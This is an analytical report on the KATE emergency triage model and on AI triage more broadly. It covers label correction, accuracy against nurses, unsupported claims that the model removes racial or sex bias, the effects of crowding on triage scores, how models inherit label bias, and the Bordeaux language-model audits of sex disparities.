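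The clinicians reviewed 19,652 records, about 13% of the total, and changed the score in 59% of them. Two kinds of change made up about two-thirds of the corrections. In 4,991 cases the clinicians moved a patient from level 3 up to level 2, and in 2,705 they moved one from level 4 down to level 5. (The 2020 paper describes the reviewers as three experts. In the journal's March 2021 issue, the researchers instead reported that there were seven, and that they could not see the nurses' scores.)

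The remaining 87% of records kept the nurse's score without review. The researchers also had clinicians score a random sample of records, and the clinicians judged that the nurses had made an error in 40% of them. If that rate held across all 147,052 records, about 59,000 of the nurses' scores were wrong. The review changed 11,682 scores, which would leave about 47,000 incorrect labels, nearly a third of the total.

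Choosing records by disagreement uses clinicians' time efficiently, but it catches inconsistent errors much better than consistent ones. Suppose nurses gave level 2 to most patients with a certain complaint and level 3 to the others more or less at random. The model would learn to predict level 2, disagree with the level 3 scores, and send those records for review. If nurses instead gave level 3 to nearly everyone with a complaint that belongs at level 2, the model would learn to predict level 3 as well, so hardly any of these records would reach a clinician.

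KATE is better able to reveal bias in nurses' triage scores if it cannot identify the patients affected. Suppose nurses gave level 2 to most White patients with chest pain but level 3 to many Black patients with the same symptoms. A model that could not identify patients' race could not learn separate rules for the two groups, so it would predict the more common score for both. If that was level 2, the model would disagree with the level 3 scores given to Black patients, and clinicians could correct them. This is an advantage of leaving race out, and a better argument for KATE than the one in the paper.

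But the model has this advantage only if it cannot infer race from proxies, the nurses described the two groups' symptoms in the same way, and the correct score is the more common one. In a hospital where most patients with chest pain were Black, the typical score could be the biased one, and the review would then pick out the patients whom nurses had scored correctly. The paper reports the patients' sex and age group, but not their race, so a reader cannot tell which situation applied.

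The argument does not rule out bias by sex. KATE receives the patient's sex, so it could learn a less urgent typical score for women with chest pain than for men. A woman's less urgent score would then match the prediction and would not be flagged for review. Bias can also go undetected when it is tied to the complaint. In the US, sickle cell disease mostly affects Black people. If nurses regularly gave level 3 to patients in a sickle cell crisis whose severe pain warranted level 2, the model could learn this error from the diagnosis without any information about race.

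### The test against nurses

The researchers set aside a random sample of 800 records for testing. An emergency nurse with a doctorate and two emergency physicians set the reference standard. Each clinician scored the records independently, and the three then discussed any disagreements with the ESI handbook available for reference. They dropped 71 records that lacked enough information or on which they could not agree, leaving 729.

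The table shows how often the nurses and two versions of KATE matched that standard. The first version learned only from nurses' scores, and the second also learned from the clinicians' corrections.

| Correct level | Records | Nurses | KATE before relabelling | KATE after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 145 | 41.4% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 277 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
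| 4 | 210 | 67.6% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 92 | 22.8% | 33.7% | 50.0% |
| All | 729 | 59.8% | 71.1% | 75.9% |

Relabelling raised KATE's accuracy by about five percentage points, with nearly all the gain at levels 2 and 5. (The paper gives the gain as 6.75%, which is relative to the earlier accuracy. Its figure of 26.9% for KATE's lead over nurses is relative too, and corresponds to 16 points.)

More surprisingly, KATE was already 11 points ahead of the nurses before any clinician had corrected a label. A model can outperform the people it learned from if their errors are inconsistent. One nurse scores a patient too high and another scores a similar patient too low, and the model learns something in between. Errors that all the nurses share don't cancel out in this way, so a large gain in accuracy is compatible with no reduction in bias. (Cancelling errors may not be the whole explanation.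 Nurses had given 58% of the level 2 patients a less urgent score, yet the uncorrected model got 68% of them right. The developers may have given rarer levels extra weight in training, but Ivanov and colleagues don't explain the result.)

The final version of KATE undertriaged 9.7% of patients, while the nurses undertriaged 19.8%. KATE also overtriaged fewer patients, 14.4% against 20.4%, so it did not reduce undertriage simply by rating everyone as more urgent. The nurses' undertriage rate is not comparable with the 3.3% that Sax and colleagues found at Kaiser, because that study judged triage by the care patients later received and this one by clinicians' reading of the notes.

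KATE also had an advantage over the nurses, because the three clinicians who set the reference standard had helped correct its training labels. KATE had therefore learned partly from their judgement, including any habits particular to them, before they graded it. Those habits could matter because the ESI leaves a lot to discretion. Each clinician's own first score matched the group's final score only 72% to 78% of the time. KATE's 75.9% was statistically indistinguishable from any of theirs, which may be the most a model can achieve on this test.

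Later hospital admissions suggest that the improvement was still mostly real. Of the 86 test patients whom the hospitals admitted, the nurses had assigned 31 to level 1 or 2, KATE assigned 52, and the clinicians assigned 53 in their final verdicts. KATE also gave these levels to more of the 613 patients who went home (82, against 51 for the nurses), which is a modest drawback if the extra urgent scores catch seriously ill people. Admission decisions have their own biases, but the three clinicians who graded KATE didn't make those decisions.

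None of these results says anything about race or sex. The main text and the supplement break down performance by hospital, by ESI level and by whether the patient was an adult or a child. The researchers knew the patients' sex, since the model used it, and could have reported the undertriage rates for men and women. (Whether 729 records would have been enough to detect a gap is a separate problem.)

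Average accuracy can hide poor performance in a subgroup, as KATE's results for children show. KATE was more accurate than the nurses for children as a whole, at 67.1% against 53.9%. But of the 14 children who belonged at level 2, KATE and the nurses each identified only four, while the three clinicians individually identified 8, 10 and 12. Among adults at level 2, KATE was right in 85.5% of cases and the nurses in 42.7%. Fourteen children are too few for a firm conclusion, and Ivanov and colleagues acknowledged that KATE needed improvement for critically ill children. Still, a model that doubled nurses' accuracy for urgent adults may have been no better than nurses for urgent children, and nobody would have known without the breakdown by age. A similar gap by race or sex could exist in the same data.

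### What the written record leaves out

The clinicians who set the reference standard never met the patients and worked from the triage nurse's notes. They could judge whether a score was consistent with those notes, but they could not tell whether the nurse had described the patient accurately.

Suppose two patients arrive with a bad headache that began suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The nurse asks the first when it started and writes "sudden severe headache". The second seems to the nurse to be exaggerating, so the nurse doesn't ask and writes "headache, history of migraine". A clinician who reads the notes could reasonably put the first patient at level 2 and the second at level 3, and so could KATE. If the nurse chose the same scores, all three would agree, and the test would count the nurse and KATE as correct for both patients, even though the second would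 still be waiting with a possible bleed.

The same difficulty affected the rule-based study of nurses by Romero Milà, Coggan and colleagues, which also relied on what the nurse had written. It affects KATE at three points, because the nurse's note supplies the model's inputs, the evidence for correcting its labels, and the evidence for grading it. Better software or more careful reviewers could not solve this without another source of information about the patient, such as a second interview or a recording of the first.

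The test may also have excluded some of the patients most relevant to measuring bias. The researchers dropped 43 of the 800 test records because the note lacked information, vital signs or a reason for the visit. If nurses document some groups less thoroughly, those groups would be underrepresented in the test. The clinicians dropped another 19 records because they could not agree on them. Those cases presumably depended heavily on discretion, and studies of nurses have tended to find the largest racial gaps in such cases.

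KATE's dependence on notes also weakens the claim that it is unaffected by working conditions. If two notes are identical, KATE will give them the same score whether the waiting room is empty or full. But a hurried nurse may write a shorter note and skip a measurement, and KATE's inputs include the number of terms in the reason for the visit and the number of missing vital signs. Crowding could therefore affect KATE's scores by changing what the nurse records.

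In hospital use, KATE also draws on the patient's existing medical record. In LMH Health's *Using AI to improve patient care* (2023), Jan Wiebe, who directs the emergency department at LMH Health in Kansas, gave the example of a patient with a fever who might not mention having had chemotherapy the week before. KATE would find the chemotherapy in the record and recommend a more urgent score. The record could therefore compensate for some of a nurse's omissions, including biased ones, but it can't show that today's headache came on suddenly, and it helps most when it is already detailed. According to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, KATE can use the record only if the person is an established patient. People who have had less access to care will tend to benefit less.

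### The claim in hospital use

Mednition funded the study, and eleven of its twelve authors were the company's employees or contractors. One of the contractors, Lisa Wolf, worked for the Emergency Nurses Association. The association has also partnered with Mednition to refine and deploy an updated version of the ESI, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *ENA and Mednition partner on ED triage system*. People with an interest in the outcome therefore decided which comparisons to make and how confidently to word the conclusions, though this doesn't make the accuracy figures wrong.

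Hospitals that use KATE have since made stronger claims than the paper did. Wiebe at LMH Health said that KATE "doesn't see race or skin color", only gender and age, and called its score "an unbiased opinion". The trade publication Becker's Hospital Review then repeated these remarks under the headline *How 1 hospital is reducing bias using AI*. Neither account includes a measurement of bias. Wiebe describes the inputs accurately but treats blindness to race as a lack of bias in general.

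Adventist HealthCare (2025), which uses KATE at three hospitals in Maryland, went further and announced that KATE was making care more equitable by finding and "eliminating systemic biases", such as those by race, age and gender. The announcement contains no data on this. KATE receives age and gender, so the argument from blindness doesn't apply to either. The 2020 study, with its four urgent children out of 14, is a reason to doubt the claim about age in particular.

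The announcement's next sentence says that the Maryland Patient Safety Center had recognized Adventist's emergency teams for reducing bias in care, but this does not appear to be evidence for KATE. Adventist News' *Hospital Recognized for Helping Address Maternal Health Disparities* appears to describe the same award, which was for completing a training programme on complications of pregnancy. The programme taught staff to recognize warning signs and examine their own biases, and the article's account of the award does not mention KATE.

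Other hospitals have published figures on accuracy. UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts began using KATE in February 2023. About 18 months later, Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program* reported that the accuracy of the hospital's ESI scores had risen from 55% to 65%. UMass Memorial Health has since extended the tool to seven emergency departments. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign* reports that undertriage of patients with high-risk presentations fell from 51.1% to 39.9% at Inspira Health in New Jersey. The article, which Becker's labels as sponsored, names Mednition as co-host of the discussion it describes.

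KATE may not account for all of the improvement, because UMass also updated its version of the ESI and Inspira also created two new nursing roles. The hospitals don't explain in these accounts how they decided which scores were correct. If they counted a nurse's score as accurate when it matched KATE's, the rise in accuracy would show only that nurses agreed with the software more often. Neither hospital gives results by race or sex, and undertriage could fall by 11 points overall while falling much less for one group.

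The most persuasive account of KATE reducing bias concerns working conditions. Ken Shanahan, the senior director of emergency medicine at UMass Memorial, told the Worcester Business Journal that nurses used to consider the department's capacity when choosing a score. Some gave sick patients a less urgent level to get them into a fast-moving treatment area, so that a clinician would see them sooner. Patients who needed hours of care then filled an area meant for quick visits. KATE has no information about which area is moving fastest, and Shanahan said that the hospital no longer sees these errors. This is a hospital manager's impression without published numbers, but the mechanism is plausible, and it fits the phrase "independent of contextual factors" far better than the claims about race do.

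Shanahan also described context that a nurse should use. If a patient with a fast pulse explains that hospitals make them anxious, the nurse may reasonably keep a less urgent score than KATE recommends. The model lacks this useful information, but relying on it can also introduce bias, because a nurse might be quicker to blame anxiety for a fast pulse in some patients than in others.

KATE is a decision support tool, so the nurse's response to an alert determines what happens to the patient. If nurses accepted its advice more readily for White patients than for Black patients, their final scores could become more biased even if KATE's scores were fair. At LMH, KATE notifies the nurse when it recommends a more urgent score. These alerts target undertriage, but they can appear only if something in the record suggests urgency, so the patient whose sudden headache went unrecorded would not trigger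 one.

No published evaluation of KATE's results by race or sex seems to have appeared since the original study. The American Hospital Association's *Hospitals Are Harnessing AI to Enhance Patient Safety* (2025) presents Adventist's use of KATE as a success, and the association also hosts a case study with Mednition on reducing bias in emergency care. The association is not disinterested, because a fund linked to it has invested in Mednition and the association's chief physician executive has joined the company's board, as Mednition announced.

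The wider research on AI triage does not fill the gap. In their review of 27 comparative studies of AI and remote triage, Ashour and colleagues described the equity findings as projections based on assumptions rather than observed outcomes. They recommended that developers check calibration within subgroups and audit for equity before hospitals adopt such models routinely. Nurses at a Los Angeles hospital have used KATE since the start of 2019. Hospitals that use it could compare nurses' scores with KATE's recommendations by patient race if they keep both scores and can link them to patients' records.

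## Crowding, speed and other outside pressures on triage

KATE's developers claim that the model is independent of nurses' working conditions, but they had no data on those conditions, so the claim has to be tested with evidence from elsewhere. It matters only if working conditions change nurses' scores, and it is true only if they can't also change the model's scores indirectly.

### What nurses describe

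In 2018, Lisa Wolf, who later co-wrote the KATE paper, and colleagues published "Triaging the emergency department, not the patient", a focus group study of 26 US emergency nurses. According to *A Deeper Exploration of How ED Nurses Triage* (2018), the nurses said that "quick look" triage, in which they choose a score without vital signs, was common. They also described choosing scores to fix problems with patient flow. Wolf's 2010 observational study had already found that nurses' scores depended on how many patients were in the department and which clinicians were on shift.

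British nurses give similar accounts. The 11 triage nurses interviewed for *Assessments Under Pressure* (Gorick, McGee and Smith, 2025) said they shortened assessments when the department was crowded and worried about missing signs of illness as a result. They also felt more likely to miss things late in a shift without a break. In *Triage Nurses’ Perceptions of Patient Safety Errors During Triage*, nurses likewise blamed fatigue and rising patient numbers for errors.

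Pressure can raise or lower a patient's triage level. Some of the British nurses, mostly less experienced ones, said they raised a patient's level when they were uncertain, to ease their own anxiety. At UMass Memorial, nurses had lowered some sick patients' levels to get them seen sooner.

In *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018) observed 118 triage interviews and found that 57% were interrupted, most often by other nurses. In two-thirds of interruptions, the triage nurse stopped the assessment to deal with the other person. Interruptions took up 17% of the time in the affected interviews, and the researchers linked them to delays and errors in assessment. A few were useful, such as when a colleague came to record an electrocardiogram.

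### What the records show

Interviews can't establish how often pressure changes a score or by how much. *The Effects of Emergency Department Crowding on Triage and Hospital Admission Decisions* measured this in 65,065 visits to a teaching hospital in the southeastern US in 2012. The odds that a nurse would give a new arrival level 1 or 2 rose by 1.1% for each additional patient in the department.

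That effect accumulates, because the department held about 25 patients at quiet times and 70 at busy ones. For a White woman aged 18 to 40 with abdominal pain, the published coefficients imply about a 13% chance of level 1 or 2 at quiet times and about 20% at busy ones. Nurses therefore gave more urgent scores when the department was crowded, the opposite of the downgrading the Emergency Nurses Association warns about. The researchers suggest that nurses under pressure choose whatever seems safest for the patient in front of them.

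But the patients may also have been sicker at busy times. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, race and complaint, but not for vital signs. It also excluded patients who walked out. If people with minor problems are more likely to leave when the wait is long, the patients left in the data on busy days will be sicker on average, and their scores will be more urgent even if nurses' judgement hasn't changed.

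Other studies have found no effect. An Australian study from 1998 found no relationship between how busy a department was and its triage scores, though it counted a weekday with 139 visits as quiet and one with 141 as busy. In South Korea, *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* found that the number of patients arriving per hour was not associated with the accuracy of nurses' scores. This is compatible with the American result, because a shift towards more urgent scores would reduce undertriage but increase overtriage, so overall accuracy could stay the same. *Evaluating the effect of emergency department crowding on triage destination* (O'Connor, Gatien and colleagues, 2014) studied 500 patients in Canada with chest pain or shortness of breath. All had already received high-acuity scores, so the study could test whether crowding changed where nurses sent them but not whether it changed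 their scores.

The evidence on time of day is just as mixed. Sax and colleagues found that visits during weekday office hours had an 8% lower risk of undertriage and a 7% lower risk of overtriage than visits at other times. Tired or thinly staffed night shifts could explain this, but so could differences in the patients or in the tests that physicians order at night. Visits to the same hospitals fell to their lowest level in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, yet the adjusted risk of undertriage was about the same as in the previous three years. This is weak evidence because the pandemic changed much else, but it gives no sign that quieter departments missed fewer emergencies.

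*Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors* (Mostafa and El-Atawi, 2025) found the reverse pattern for nights in hospitals in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nurses' scores were accurate for 63% of patients at night, 54% during the day and 48% in the evening, the busiest shift. But only 68 of the 800 patients came at night, and the comparison did not adjust for how ill patients were. The paper also reports average triage times of about two seconds, which can't be right, so its figures need confirmation.

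### The fast track in St Paul

Rushing triage could also widen the gaps between groups. *Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system* (Boley, Sidebottom and colleagues, 2022) looked for this effect at a hospital in St Paul, Minnesota, that had introduced a fast track in early 2019 to see patients sooner.

The triage nurse there took vital signs and assigned an ESI level as usual, then immediately decided whether the patient could go to the fast track, a separate area with five recliners. Eligible patients were at level 3, 4 or 5, could walk and talk, and were not critically ill in the nurse's judgement. A physician assistant or nurse practitioner treated patients in the fast track, while an emergency physician usually treated those in the main department.

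The researchers matched 5,151 visits by Black patients with 7,179 visits by White patients. Matched visits had to agree exactly on sex, age band, type of insurance, time of arrival (in three blocks), complaint, and whether any vital sign was abnormal. The researchers then weighted the White patients' visits so that both groups had the same mix of these characteristics.

| | Black patients | White patients |
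|---|---|---|
| Given a high-acuity score (levels 1 to 3) | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| Sent to the fast track | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| Sent to the fast track, among levels 4 and 5 | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| Sent to the fast track, among levels 1 to 3 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Average wait for a bed | 54 minutes | 57 minutes |

Black patients' odds of a high-acuity score were 27% lower (odds ratio 0.73, confidence interval 0.66 to 0.81), and their odds of going to the fast track were 28% higher (odds ratio 1.28, confidence interval 1.12 to 1.46). The high-acuity group consisted mostly of level 3 patients, so the difference in scores mainly reflects who got level 3 rather than level 4 or 5. That choice depends on expected resources, so the difference is not good evidence about missed emergencies.

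Most of the gap in fast-track use came from the ESI scores. Among patients at levels 4 and 5, nurses sent the same share of each group to the fast track. If Black patients had received high-acuity scores as often as White patients, and nurses had otherwise used the fast track as they did, about 19% of Black patients would have gone there, close to the White patients' 18.5%. The additional quick decision therefore seems to have added little. (Boley and colleagues argue that nurses made both decisions at practically the same moment. A nurse who already had the fast track in mind might have picked a score to fit.)

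The study can't show that speed caused either gap, because all the visits took place after the hospital introduced the fast track, and the researchers did not measure how long each assessment took or how crowded the department was. Testing whether speed was a cause would require comparing the gaps before and after the change, ideally alongside a similar hospital that changed nothing. The matching was also coarse, since a slightly fast pulse and a dangerously fast one both counted as an abnormal vital sign.

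The fast track may not have been responsible. Boley and colleagues cite a similar matched study by Schrader and Lewis (2013) in a department without a fast track, where Black patients' scores were also less urgent, by 0.1 to 0.3 of a level for nearly every complaint. The harm differed, though, since Black patients in that department waited about 11 minutes longer than White patients, while those in St Paul waited slightly less but were more likely to see someone other than a physician.

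*Patient sex, racial and ethnic disparities in emergency department triage* (Patel, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether pressure widens the gaps. It analyzed 186,840 visits to three departments in the southeastern US, adjusting for average waiting time, time of day and day of the week. Differences by race and sex remained, and women who were Hispanic or not White were generally the least likely to be assigned level 1 or 2. The differences did not change significantly with waiting time. Waiting time is only a rough measure of the pressure on one nurse at one moment, and the study could have missed a small effect. Still, in a study this large, the result suggests that crowding is not the main cause of bias between groups, and that most of the bias would remain if crowding were relieved.

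Quick triage can also be reasonably accurate. In *Early Rooming Triage*, Zhang, Shy and Genes (2022) studied 238,457 walk-in visits to a Manhattan hospital where a nurse and a registration clerk chose a treatment area after a brief conversation, without vital signs. These staff sent 89% of the patients who went on to have a severe outcome, such as hospital admission or sepsis, to the medium- or high-acuity area. But about half of all patients were sent to those two areas, which partly explains why the method caught so much serious illness. The study did not report accuracy by race or compare the quick method with a slower one.

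### What a fixed model guarantees

A trained model is a function that turns a set of inputs *x* into a score, *s* = *f*(*x*). If the function is fixed and crowding is not one of its inputs, the same *x* always produces the same *s*, whether there are 25 patients in the department or 70. This consistency, which a nurse can't guarantee, is the true part of the claim about KATE and working conditions.

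The guarantee holds only if developers do not retrain the model or change its settings between the two patients, and if its inputs do not include a proxy for crowding, such as the hour of arrival. Even then, the scores will be consistent but not necessarily accurate. A model that gives too low a score to patients in a sickle cell crisis will do so at any time of day.

Most importantly, the guarantee applies only once the inputs exist. Crowding can still affect triage if it changes *x*, if it influenced the scores from which developers derived *f*, or if it changes what the nurse does with *s*.

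**Hurried measurements.** Suppose a patient with pneumonia is breathing 26 times a minute. On a quiet shift the nurse counts the breaths, and the model receives a danger sign. On a crowded shift the nurse is interrupted and leaves the field blank or enters a guess of 18. The model has done exactly what it guarantees, but the patient gets a less urgent score because the department was busy. Where nurses use quick-look triage, the model may have almost no measurements to work with. KATE's developers excluded visits that lacked four or more vital signs, so their accuracy figures don't apply to such a department. (If nurses skip measurements more often for some groups, this also becomes a source of bias between groups.)

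**Training scores assigned under pressure.** A model trained on nurses' scores learns from crowded shifts as well as quiet ones. The young woman with abdominal pain had about a 13% chance of being assigned level 1 or 2 in a quiet department and a 20% chance in a busy one. A model trained on those scores without data on how busy the department was would estimate a chance somewhere in between at all hours. If patients with a certain complaint came mostly on busy evenings, the model would give the busy-evening score even to someone who arrived with that complaint on a quiet morning.

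Training on hospital admissions instead might not avoid this problem. *The Effects of Emergency Department Crowding on Triage and Hospital Admission Decisions* found that the odds of admission also rose by 0.7% with each additional patient. The researchers suspect that busy physicians admit borderline patients because it takes less time and thought than arranging a safe discharge.

A hurried nurse might miss an error in a model's recommendation by accepting it without checking, or might dismiss a correct alert because there is no bed for another level 2 patient. *Understanding triage assessment of acuity by emergency nurses* (Gorick, McGee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 28 interview and observation studies and found that nurses under pressure manipulated triage tools to control the situation in the department. Those tools were mostly conventional scales, so the review doesn't show how nurses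 treat a trained model, but software that recommends a score doesn't remove their reasons for doing this. The review also cites studies in which nurses predicted deaths and admissions at least as well as triage algorithms did, so overriding the advice is not always a mistake.

### Whether a score should respond to crowding

Many nurses would disagree with the assumption made so far that any effect of working conditions is a fault. Triage exists because there are too few beds and staff to see everyone at once, and a nurse with one free bed has to compare patients with each other. Peta, Day and colleagues (2023, *Journal of Emergency Nursing*) describe the goal as getting the right person to the right place in time "within the context of resource availability". One nurse quoted in the review by Gorick and colleagues works out who is sickest "based on all the others who are waiting". A model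 that scores each patient separately doesn't make that comparison.

Zhang and colleagues propose adjusting triage to the number of patients. When the high-acuity area has room, staff could send borderline patients there to be safe, and when it is full, they could reserve it for the clearest cases.

This is a good argument for letting crowding influence where patients go, but a weaker one for letting it change their acuity scores. A patient with a 12% risk of critical illness has the same risk when the beds are full. A hospital could give a bed to anyone above 10% on a quiet night and anyone above 15% on a busy one, and still record this patient's risk as 12% on both. If the nurse lowers the score instead, the record no longer shows that a patient at risk had to wait, and managers lose evidence that the department needs more beds. The false score may also end up in the training data for the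 next model.

Moving the cut-off can still affect groups differently, even though the model is fixed. Suppose the model gives most of the urgent patients in one group a risk of about 30%, but gives most of those in another group about 12% because it has less information about them. A 10% cut-off would catch most of the urgent patients in both groups, but a 15% cut-off would miss most of those in the second. A model with similar undertriage rates across groups on quiet nights could therefore have very unequal rates when the department is full and the hospital raises the cut-off.

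## Models trained to copy nurses' triage decisions

Crowding can distort the scores a model learns from without favouring any group. Label bias is error in those scores that differs between groups. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) describes human label bias as a mismatch between the labels people gave and what developers want to predict, which systematically disfavours one group.

Any model trained to reproduce triage scores can learn the biases of the people who assigned them. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* presents a South Korean model based on 133,198 patients. It argues for automation on the grounds that fatigue, cognitive bias and crowding make human triage unreliable, yet people assigned the triage levels that the model learned to predict. Jeremiah Hinson, who teaches emergency medicine at Johns Hopkins, told Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, that an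 algorithm trained on biased decisions can be expected to "make similarly biased decisions". But it may be much less or much more biased than the nurses, depending on what it can infer about the patients.

### How a blind model inherits bias

Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups arrive with identical symptoms, and all 200 belong at level 2. Nurses give level 2 to 80 patients in group A and 40 in group B, and level 3 to the rest. A developer trains a model on these scores without using group as an input. For any set of inputs, the model returns the score that nurses most often gave to patients with those inputs.

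If the inputs contain no information about patients' group, the model can't tell the 200 patients apart. Nurses gave level 2 to 120 of them (60%), so the model gives level 2 to everyone. This removes the 40-point gap and all 80 of the nurses' errors.

Now suppose one input is a perfect proxy for group. Nurses gave level 2 to most patients with group A's value of that input and level 3 to most patients with group B's value, so the model gives level 2 to everyone in group A and no one in group B. The gap in level 2 assignments grows from 40 percentage points to 100, even though the model isn't given patients' group.

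The outcome also depends on how often nurses are right overall. If they had given level 2 to 50 patients in group A and 30 in group B, the pooled rate would be 40%. A model without the proxy would then give everyone level 3. It would treat the groups equally but undertriage all 200 patients, whereas the nurses would have undertriaged 120.

| Nurses' level 2 scores (A, B) | Clue to group in the inputs | Model's level 2 scores (A, B) |
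|---|---|---|
| 80, 40 | None | 100, 100 |
| 80, 40 | Perfect proxy | 100, 0 |
| 50, 30 | None | 0, 0 |

Most proxies are imperfect, and a small change in a proxy's accuracy can greatly change the model's decisions. In the earlier example, nurses scored 80 patients in group A and 40 in group B correctly. If the proxy points to the right group for 70% of patients, then of the 100 patients with group B's value, 70 are from group B and 30 are from group A. Nurses gave level 2 to 28 and 24 of them respectively, a majority of 52, so the model still gives everyone level 2. If the proxy is right for 80% of patients, the total falls to 48 and the model gives all patients with group B's value level 3. It then gives level 2 to 80 patients in group A and 20 in group B, a gap of 60 percentage points.

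The jump happens because the model returns only the most common label. With a perfect proxy, a model that reported probabilities would give group A an 80% chance of level 2 and group B a 40% chance, which reproduces the nurses' gap without enlarging it. But someone would still have to turn each probability into a level, and a 50% cut-off would bring back the all-or-nothing result. Collecting more records from the same nurses wouldn't help either, because it would only make the estimates of those two rates more precise.

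When urgency is hard to predict, it takes less bias in nurses' decisions for a model trained on them to miss more urgent patients than the nurses did. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyzes a model that knows or can infer each person's group and is trained on data in which labellers have marked some of group B's positive cases as negative. In triage terms, suppose that 80% of group B patients with a certain presentation are truly urgent, and that nurses miss 40% of the urgent ones. The records will show only 48% as urgent (0.8 × 0.6). Because this is less than half, the model that best fits the records will flag nobody in group B with that presentation, so it will miss even the 60% of urgent patients whom the nurses caught.

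Biased decisions can also make a model favour the group they harmed. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) examines labels that exist only when a decision-maker acts. A medical example is a test result, which exists only if a physician orders the test. If physicians require stronger signs of illness before testing one group, the patients they test from that group will tend to be sicker, and a model trained on the results may overestimate the group's risk. This doesn't correct the bias in a model trained on triage scores, because nurses score every patient and the label is the biased decision itself.

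### Bias without a proxy

If nurses underrate a symptom that one group reports more often, a model trained to copy their decisions can inherit that bias even if nothing in its inputs reveals a patient's group.

Heart attacks are a plausible case. *Gender disparities in coronary artery disease* cites an analysis of more than a million patients with heart attacks and related conditions, in which women had 33% lower odds of chest pain than men and 22% higher odds of shortness of breath. *Sex differences in in-hospital mortality following a first acute myocardial infarction* covers 4,859 patients from three emergency departments. The women had more atypical symptoms and less urgent triage scores than the men, and waited an average of 63 minutes for a physician, compared with 43 for the men.

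Suppose 100 men and 100 women arrive with heart attacks that should be triaged at level 2. Chest pain affects 80 of the men and 60 of the women, and the others have only nausea and fatigue. Nurses give level 2 to 80% of the patients with chest pain and 40% of those without it, regardless of sex, so 72 men and 64 women get level 2. A model that returns the nurses' most common score for each set of symptoms gives level 2 to everyone with chest pain and nobody else, so 80 men and 60 women get it, and the gap between the sexes grows from 8 percentage points to 20.

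The model does not use the patient's sex, but this does not prevent bias. Removing nausea and fatigue from its inputs would discard information it needs, so the developer would have to correct the scores of patients with these symptoms, both men and women.

### The Bordeaux experiments

A group at the University of Bordeaux has built models that copy nurses' triage decisions in order to look for bias in those decisions. *AI-Driven Emergency Patient Flow Optimization*, by Russon, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, surveys bias in emergency care and warns that algorithms trained on biased triage decisions could perpetuate the bias. It suggests using AI to detect the bias instead.

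The first full study was *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers further trained four existing language models on records from Bordeaux University Hospital to predict the nurse's score. They then changed the references to the patient's sex in the notes and compared the models' scores before and after, a method borrowed from tests for discrimination in hiring. According to *Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), a press release from the French medical research institute Inserm, the data covered more than 480,000 visits. About 5% of women's scores were less urgent than a man's would have been with the same record, and 1.8% were more urgent. The bias was stronger when the nurse was a woman or the patient reported more pain, and weaker when the nurse had more experience.

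The follow-up, *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), gives a smaller estimate and much more detail. It uses 144,888 adult visits from 2016 to 2021, half for training and half for testing. The researchers excluded level 1 patients, whom staff often take straight to resuscitation without recording a score. They also excluded patients with sex-specific conditions such as pregnancy, because swapping the sex in those records would make no sense.

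The model agreed with the nurses fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.718. This measure is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it gives larger disagreements more weight. In published comparisons of human experts, values range from 0.61 to 0.81. The model's triage level was within one level of the nurse's 98.9% of the time, but always predicting level 3 would have achieved about 94%.

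A second language model then rewrote each test record to switch the patient's sex. Two reviewers checked 500 of the rewritten French records and classed none as failures. The switch changed 8.4% of the scores, but most of the changes cancelled out.

| Change to the record | Score became less urgent | Score became more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Woman to man | 3.8% | 4.6% |

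Across both directions, the female version received the less urgent score more often than the male version did, by 1.1 percentage points (confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). The average difference was about a hundredth of a triage level, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider unlikely to matter clinically for any individual patient. They calculate that, at the same rate across France, women would receive less urgent scores about 110,000 more times a year, but they warn that this assumes, without evidence, that nurses behave as the model does.

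The worked example shows why that assumption is doubtful. The model returned the single most likely score for each record, so it could have erased some of the nurses' bias and exaggerated the rest. The 1.1 points therefore measure the model's bias by sex, and the nurses' bias could be larger or smaller. The researchers acknowledge that the model may distort what it learned. They also trained it only once, so the confidence interval doesn't include variation between training runs.

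Editing a record can also shift its score for reasons unrelated to sex. In one check, the researchers removed the separate field for sex and changed only the wording of the notes. On balance, scores became more urgent whichever way the sex was changed, by 10 points for men rewritten as women and 12 points for women rewritten as men. Only the difference between those two shifts can reflect the patient's sex. The main result combines both kinds of edit, which should cancel most of this side effect, but the side effect was many times larger than the bias the study was trying to measure.

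Nearly all of the difference came from patients triaged by female nurses. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that an artefact of the model would not depend on who did the triage. Their argument is some reassurance, but the nurse's sex was one of the model's inputs, and male nurses had triaged only about a fifth of the patients, so the model had fewer of their decisions to learn from. A smaller model trained only on Bordeaux records also showed a difference by sex, so the bias is less likely to have come mainly from the general text on which language models are first trained.

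The researchers repeated the test on 76,432 visits to a Boston hospital and found a 2.2-point gap in the same direction. This test is less comparable to triage because it used discharge notes written after the patient's stay, although the researchers screened them for sections that would not have been relevant at triage. Changing the patient's sex altered 28% of the scores, so this model was far more sensitive to edits in general.

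They then trained another model on the Boston records after removing the sex field and making the wording gender-neutral. The original model had scored men as more urgent than women by an average of 0.033 of a level. In the neutral version, the difference was 0.0005 (interval −0.013 to 0.013), and agreement with the recorded scores rose slightly, from 0.603 to 0.627. For sex, at least, removing the explicit references was enough to eliminate the average gap.

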